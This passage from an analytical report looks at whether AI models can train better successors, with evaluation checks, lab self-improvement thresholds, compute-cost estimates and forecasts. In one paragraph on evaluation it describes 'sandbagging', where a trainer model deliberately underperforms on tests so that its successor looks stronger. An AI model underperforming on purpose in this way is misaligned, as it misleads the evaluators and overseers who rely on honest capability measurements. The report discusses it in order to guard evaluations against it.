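The test compares models with humans on the cases where experts agree most. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. On ordinary proposals, human judgment may be little better than the models'. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

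Discussion improved agreement among the researchers, but no one has shown that discussion between agents improves their choices. Running a small experiment is still the most reliable remedy for poor judgment. A trainer with poor judgment can therefore still succeed, but it has to test more bad ideas to find a good one, which lowers the compute multiplier of the whole project.

### How to check a claim

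Someone who announces that a model trained a better successor is making a claim about cause and effect. König and colleagues define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the expected result with the change minus the expected result without it. The same definition works for a change of trainer:

effect = E[score | AI trainer] − E[score | human team]

with the same starting materials and budget for both. König and colleagues then ask four things about such an estimate: whether it is more than noise, whether the supposed cause really produced it, whether it holds in other settings, and whether the score measures the intended ability. Applied to a successor, these lead to seven checks:

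1. Human experts work on the same problem with the same data, starting code and total compute.
2. No stronger model contributes to the training data, either directly or through public collections of its answers.
3. Someone outside the project chooses the final tests in advance, and the trainer never sees them or their scores.
4. The team retrains the final recipe with several seeds and at two or more model sizes. Ideally, it also repeats the whole campaign.
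5. A public log records every human decision, including approvals, messages to the agents and abandoned campaigns.
6. The reported cost includes failed trials, evaluations and the compute used to run the agents.
7. The successor and the trainer take the same tests, with the same tools and the same amount of reasoning.

A claim that a trainer improved a smaller model mainly requires checks 3 and 4. A claim that the trainer matched human experts also requires checks 1, 5 and 6. Only check 7 can establish that a successor is better than its trainer. Check 2 matters whenever a stronger model exists.

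The final tests should be new as well as hidden. König and colleagues point out that newer models need much less compute than older ones to reach a given benchmark score, partly because methods have improved, but perhaps also because training data increasingly resembles the benchmarks. A successor is always newer than its trainer, so it could score higher on an old test just because its training data is more like that test. The tests should also be run in full. Researchers sometimes estimate a benchmark score from a small subset of the questions, but these estimates fail for the most capable models, the ones that matter here.

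A comparison with the trainer also assumes that the trainer does its best. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, discusses "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on an evaluation than it would in real use. A trainer that underperformed in this way could make its successor look better than itself. OpenAI suggests finding a testing method that overcomes the problem, or assuming that the model's real ability is at the upper end of the plausible range.

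The table applies the seven checks to four projects from earlier sections.

| Check | autoresearch | A-Evolve-Training | Athanor | Flint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline at equal compute | Partly: same machine, search cost excluded | Partly: human entries, compute unknown | Partly: Alibaba's model, compute not compared | No |
| No stronger teacher | Yes: the data was fixed | Unclear | No: much of the data came from a stronger model | Unclear |
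| Held-out tests | Partly: a larger model than in the search | Partly: the leaderboard guided the search | Yes: six hidden tasks | Unclear |
| Several seeds and sizes | Partly: two sizes | Partly: noise measured, one size compared | No: one campaign, one size | No: one model |
| Log of human decisions | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Total search cost | Partly: about 700 trials in two days | Partly: four rounds of eight agents | Yes: about $11,800 | No |
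| Better than the trainer | No | No evidence | No | No evidence |

None of the four projects passes every check, and none has a human baseline at equal compute. The best evidence for autoresearch is that, as Latent Space reports, its changes carried over to a larger model. The gains in some other studies disappeared in larger models or longer runs. Flint is the most impressive product of the four, but its developer has published the least of the information outsiders would need to judge how much of it an AI system designed.

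Athanor could fill its main gaps at moderate cost. A team of engineers would get the same base model, datasets, starter code and 3,086 processor-hours as the agents, and the resulting models would be compared on the hidden tasks. Three campaigns by agents and three by engineers would cost about $65,000 in processor time, plus the engineers' pay. Leaving out the datasets of worked solutions generated by a stronger model would also remove the main doubt about where the successor's ability came from.

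### How the laboratories define self-improvement

OpenAI and Anthropic each define this ability because their safety policies require stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds.

A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stronger security controls.

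A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would recognise this in one of two ways. The early indicator is an agent that is better at research than human scientists. The late indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. At this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

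In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to a company statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI released publicly.

According to the forum post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, Anthropic has used a doubling of the pace of progress as its threshold for acceleration, instead of a fivefold increase. Anthropic has also tested whether its models can do the work of an entry-level researcher. Rank and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could not, although it sped up some tasks.

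The forum post criticises OpenAI's late indicator as too slow and too vague. If "several months" means six, that period at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years of progress. Including progress made while the pace was rising, the post estimates that about three years of progress would occur before the threshold took effect. OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement precisely enough for anyone to measure it. The early indicator could take effect sooner, but people would have to agree on what counts as a superhuman research scientist.

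These thresholds mostly measure how much AI speeds up a company, whereas the seven checks measure what a trainer can do by itself, so their results can differ. A wasteful trainer with a large enough budget could produce a better successor, but too slowly to accelerate the company's progress. Conversely, staff who make every important decision could work five times as fast with AI assistants, even if none of those assistants could train a successor alone. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold just by being a very good assistant.

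OpenAI's late indicator requires the model to have caused the faster progress, so it also needs a baseline. A company with many more processors than it had in 2024 might improve its models faster without any help from AI. To attribute the speed-up to a model, the company would have to estimate how quickly the same staff could have progressed with the new processors but without the model.

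## What a first full attempt would probably cost and deliver

A trainer can waste a lot of compute and still produce a better successor if its budget is large enough. Nobody has yet published a full attempt by a strong model to train its own successor, so we can only guess how much compute it would waste. The estimate below is an illustration that uses measured figures where they exist. Readers can replace any input they disagree with and recalculate.

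### Adding up the waste

As before, C₀ is the compute that experts used to train the trainer. Suppose that the trainer's own choices raise the compute needed to reach a given loss, relative to those experts' recipe, by these factors:

| Source of waste | Factor | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worse data | 1.5 | On nanochat, a better public corpus had a compute multiplier of about 1.37 |
| Worse hyperparameters | 1.2 | A predicted learning rate cost 2% extra compute, while a badly chosen one in a common baseline doubled the cost |
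| Worse architecture | 1.1 | One plausible design that Microsoft AI rejected was 6% less efficient per operation and 27% less per unit of time |
| Failed runs | 1.3 | This is the average cost of losing about one full run in four |

The factors multiply to about 2.6, so the trainer's compute multiplier is 1/2.6, or 0.39. With a budget of five times C₀, the successor would have 5/2.6, or about 1.9, times the trainer's effective compute (the compute the experts' recipe would need for the same result). Its reducible loss should be about 11% lower than the trainer's. With a budget equal to C₀, its reducible loss would be about 18% higher. The successor would match the trainer at a budget of about 2.6 times C₀.

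A company that waits a year or so will have five times as much compute anyway. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by November 2026 compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At fourfold a year, a training budget grows fivefold in about 14 months.

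Multiplying the factors assumes that the mistakes don't interact, but they might. A different data mixture can change the best learning rate, and when researchers combined several improvements to the LSTM, the total gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other three at their original values. The last column gives the successor's effective compute as a multiple of the trainer's, with a budget of five times C₀.

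| Factor changed | Range | Total waste | Successor's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.7 to 5.1 | 2.9 to 0.97 |
| Failed runs | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2.5 to 1.3 |
| Hyperparameters | 1.02 to 2.0 | 2.2 to 4.3 | 2.3 to 1.2 |
| Architecture | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 2.1 to 1.5 |
| All four together | – | 1.02 to 16.8 | 4.9 to 0.3 |

Data is the only factor that can cancel the whole advantage by itself, and it is the hardest to estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, argues that most of the recent gains in training efficiency may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Leading laboratories spend billions of dollars on data and training tasks that a trainer can't download. Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had more than $1 billion in revenue. The upper value of 3.0 applies if the trainer's data is a year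 out of date, training efficiency improves tenfold a year, and half of that improvement, on a logarithmic scale, comes from data.

Estimates of the compute needed to tune hyperparameters vary nearly as widely as those for failed runs, but a careful trainer should end up near the low end. Lourie and colleagues found that the effective number of hyperparameters fell to about one as their models grew, so larger models tolerate imperfect settings. Small models need much more tuning, but tuning them takes little compute.

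### The waste in months

A recipe that needs 2.6 times as much compute as the experts' is about as good as the experts' recipe was some months earlier. If recipes become r times as efficient every year, the lag in months is

12 × ln(2.6)/ln(r)

For r = 3, this gives about ten months.

A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of using open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both estimates alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These estimates support one another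 less than they appear to, because Epoch AI's is about pre-training compute and the one in *The Price of Progress* is about the price of running finished models.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's essay puts the most likely rate at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given score. Companies can also lower that minimum by copying a leader's methods or training on its model's answers, so sixtyfold is probably too high for a trainer that has no stronger model to learn from.

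| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag that a waste of 2.6 represents | Waste from using a recipe nine months out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 months | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 2.3 |
| 4-fold | 8 months | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 5.6 |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 22 |

Fast progress makes a given amount of waste seem small, because experts were that inefficient only recently. But it also means that outdated knowledge wastes more compute. If the true rate is tenfold a year, a trainer whose knowledge is nine months behind the recipe that produced it would need 5.6 times as much compute as that recipe, so five times as much would not be enough.

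If training runs grow fourfold a year and recipes improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, the successor's 1.9-fold lead would equal about three months of normal progress.

The successor would also be well behind what people could have built. During the 14 months in which the budget grew fivefold, the experts' recipe would have become about 3.6 times as efficient. With the same compute, their next model would have about nine times the effective compute of the trainer's successor, unless the trainer had picked up the same improvements. A first attempt could therefore meet the third standard, outperforming its trainer, but fall far short of the second, matching experts at equal compute.

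### Three starting points

How much a trainer wastes depends heavily on what it has at the start. It might have only public knowledge, such as papers, open datasets and open training code. It might have a laboratory's own code, including its data-preparation programs, and the results of past experiments, or all of that plus advice from the laboratory's researchers. The factors in this table are guesses, like the ones above.

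| Starting point | Data | Hyperparameters | Architecture | Failed runs | Total waste | Effective compute with five times C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge only | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Laboratory's code and past results | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with human advice | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

With only public knowledge, the successor would barely beat its trainer, and one serious mistake would put it behind. A company in this position usually has ways to catch up. Denain and Wu (2026) list several in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*: reading publications, hearing rumours, training on a leading model's answers, studying how such a model behaves, or just learning that something is possible. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million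 exchanges from Claude. If the trainer is already the strongest model, it can still read publications, but it has no stronger model to copy.

A trainer with the laboratory's code and past results can largely repeat the recipe that produced it, with a bigger model and more text. Those results show which data mixture worked, how the learning rate changed with model size and what caused earlier runs to fail. The attempt may therefore waste little, but it may also involve little that is new. Most of the successor's advantage would come from the larger budget, so the result would be impressive engineering but would provide little evidence of whether the trainer can do research.

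Human advice would probably save less compute, but a brief, well-timed suggestion can matter, as when Athanor's operator prompted the agents to share their models. Such advice also weakens the claim of autonomy.

Only a few companies can give an AI trainer the code and results behind a frontier model. A first success is therefore most likely inside one of them, where outsiders will find it hardest to check how much of the recipe was new.

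### Experiments

The sum so far covers only the final run. Developers spend much more on the experiments that lead up to it. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute spending that went to the final training of released models at three companies:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
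| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from a video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and without that family of models its share would be about 12%. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between the two is probably smaller in computation than in spending.

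Automated research has a similar pattern. In the Athanor campaign, the training steps that led to the final model used about a fifth of the processor time.

The estimate depends heavily on whether "five times C₀" covers only the final run or the whole project. If it covers the whole project and the trainer divides it as MiniMax did, only 1.13 C₀ would be left for the final run, and the successor would have 0.44 times the trainer's effective compute. With OpenAI's split, it would have 0.19 times. For the successor to match the trainer's effective compute, more than half of the budget would have to go to the final run.

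A project that gives the full five times C₀ to the final run, and keeps the same ratio of research to final training as these companies, would need 22 to 52 times C₀ in total. If the final training of a model good enough to act as trainer cost $100 million, the successor's final run would cost $500 million at the same prices, and the whole project would cost $2.2 billion to $5.2 billion. This probably overstates the cost of a single attempt, because a company's research also serves models it has yet to build. A trainer that repeats its laboratory's recipe could skip most of the experiments. One that starts from public knowledge would need many more of them, and its final run would also be less efficient.

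### One bad run, and post-training

The factor of 1.3 for failed runs is an average over many runs, so it doesn't describe what happens to a trainer that can afford only one large run. If about 23% of runs fail and the trainer starts again each time, it needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.23), or about 1.3, runs per success. With money for only one run, it has a 77% chance of producing a successor with 2.5 times its own effective compute and a 23% chance of producing nothing useful, so the 1.9 in the original sum is not a possible outcome.

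The trainer could reduce the risk by doing two half-size runs. Each would produce a model with about 1.3 times the trainer's effective compute, and if failures were independent, the chance that both would fail would be about 5%. But a bug in the training code would ruin both runs, and agents that succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks could miss it. The trainer might then spend its remaining budget on post-training a damaged model.

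The estimate leaves out post-training because the scaling law doesn't cover it and, as Epoch AI's essay notes, developers publish too little about how much compute it uses to work out a trend. The addition is substantial, since Beam's reinforcement learning used more processor time than its pre-training. Weaker post-training could also easily erase a lead of 1.9 times in pre-training. Athanor's agents started from the same base model as Alibaba's developers and still finished well behind Alibaba's best reasoning model. If the successor fell that far behind after post-training, few users would notice that it predicted text slightly better.

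### Whether compute or ideas set the pace

Researchers disagree about what would limit an automated laboratory. Thousands of fast agents should speed up progress enormously if it depends mainly on ideas and the work of testing them, but if the main limit is compute for experiments, the agents will spend most of their time waiting for it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which both matter equally. The rate at which researchers find more efficient recipes is proportional to

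√(L × K)

where L is research labour and K is compute for experiments. With K fixed, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra applies this to a new estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled. Because some of that progress comes from growing training budgets, the recipes themselves must be improving two to three times as fast as before, which implies a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

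The estimate that progress has doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

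This is the best evidence that a shortage of experiment compute doesn't stop AI from speeding up research, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

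*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence that the most valuable improvements help more as training runs grow, which makes them hard to find in small runs. The argument that compute is the limit rests partly on this evidence. Epoch AI's essay calls the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky.

The essay also describes how economists of AI research estimate the extra software progress that results from extra research effort, a calculation on which much of the debate depends. If the return is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it is below 1, the process fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and assume that software improves threefold a year. A higher rate would make an acceleration more likely, while improvements that depend on large runs would make it less likely. The essay draws no conclusion about the net effect.

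Companies with little compute offer some practical evidence for both sides. Epoch AI writes that these companies find it harder to run experiments and train larger models, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. Yet DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

Ideas and compute can also partly replace each other. Companies spend so much on experiments because they don't know which ideas will work, so a trainer with better judgment would need fewer experiments. Current models' poor results on *TASTE* suggest that they don't yet have that judgment, at least for safety research. Working faster doesn't make up for poor judgment when agents spend most of their time waiting for jobs to finish, as Athanor's did.

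Neither limit is severe for a single attempt that repeats a known recipe, because such an attempt needs few new ideas and few experiments. Both limits become important if the successor then has to improve on the recipe.

### Forecasts

Most forecasts concern something harder than one better successor, namely an AI system that can replace a laboratory's researchers.

In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. One reason was that models can complete increasingly long tasks. METR estimates that the length of tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and around 12 hours in early 2026. Clark did not expect a model to train its successor in 2026, and thought this would be harder at the frontier because the models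 are much more expensive and many people work extremely hard on them. Clark also doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but argued that it could improve itself without them, only more slowly.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. A company that publishes a target has reasons to sound confident, although OpenAI says it met its previous one, an automated "research intern", on time in September 2026. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

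The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published the earliest predicted dates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the world's best human researchers. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, the most optimistic of them had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

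METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a level to which their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Several methods then lead to similar dates:

- Extending the recent trend in models' research judgment gives July to September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027.
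- Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Restricting the group's full model to scenarios that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between the four separate methods is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they rely heavily on data from one company, much of it redacted or self-reported. The group published quickly and says its modelling may contain errors, though it doubts these would change the main conclusions.

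Sceptics expected much slower progress. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%, though that is a far more demanding goal than the one estimated here, training one better model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but the bottom of its range is not, so the sceptics could still be right about the pace.

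A better successor could arrive before any of these dates, because a large enough budget can make up for poor research. The main obstacle may be that no company has a good reason to pay for such an attempt. As long as its own researchers, with AI assistance, can get a better model from the same processors, giving an AI trainer the whole budget would set the company back several months.
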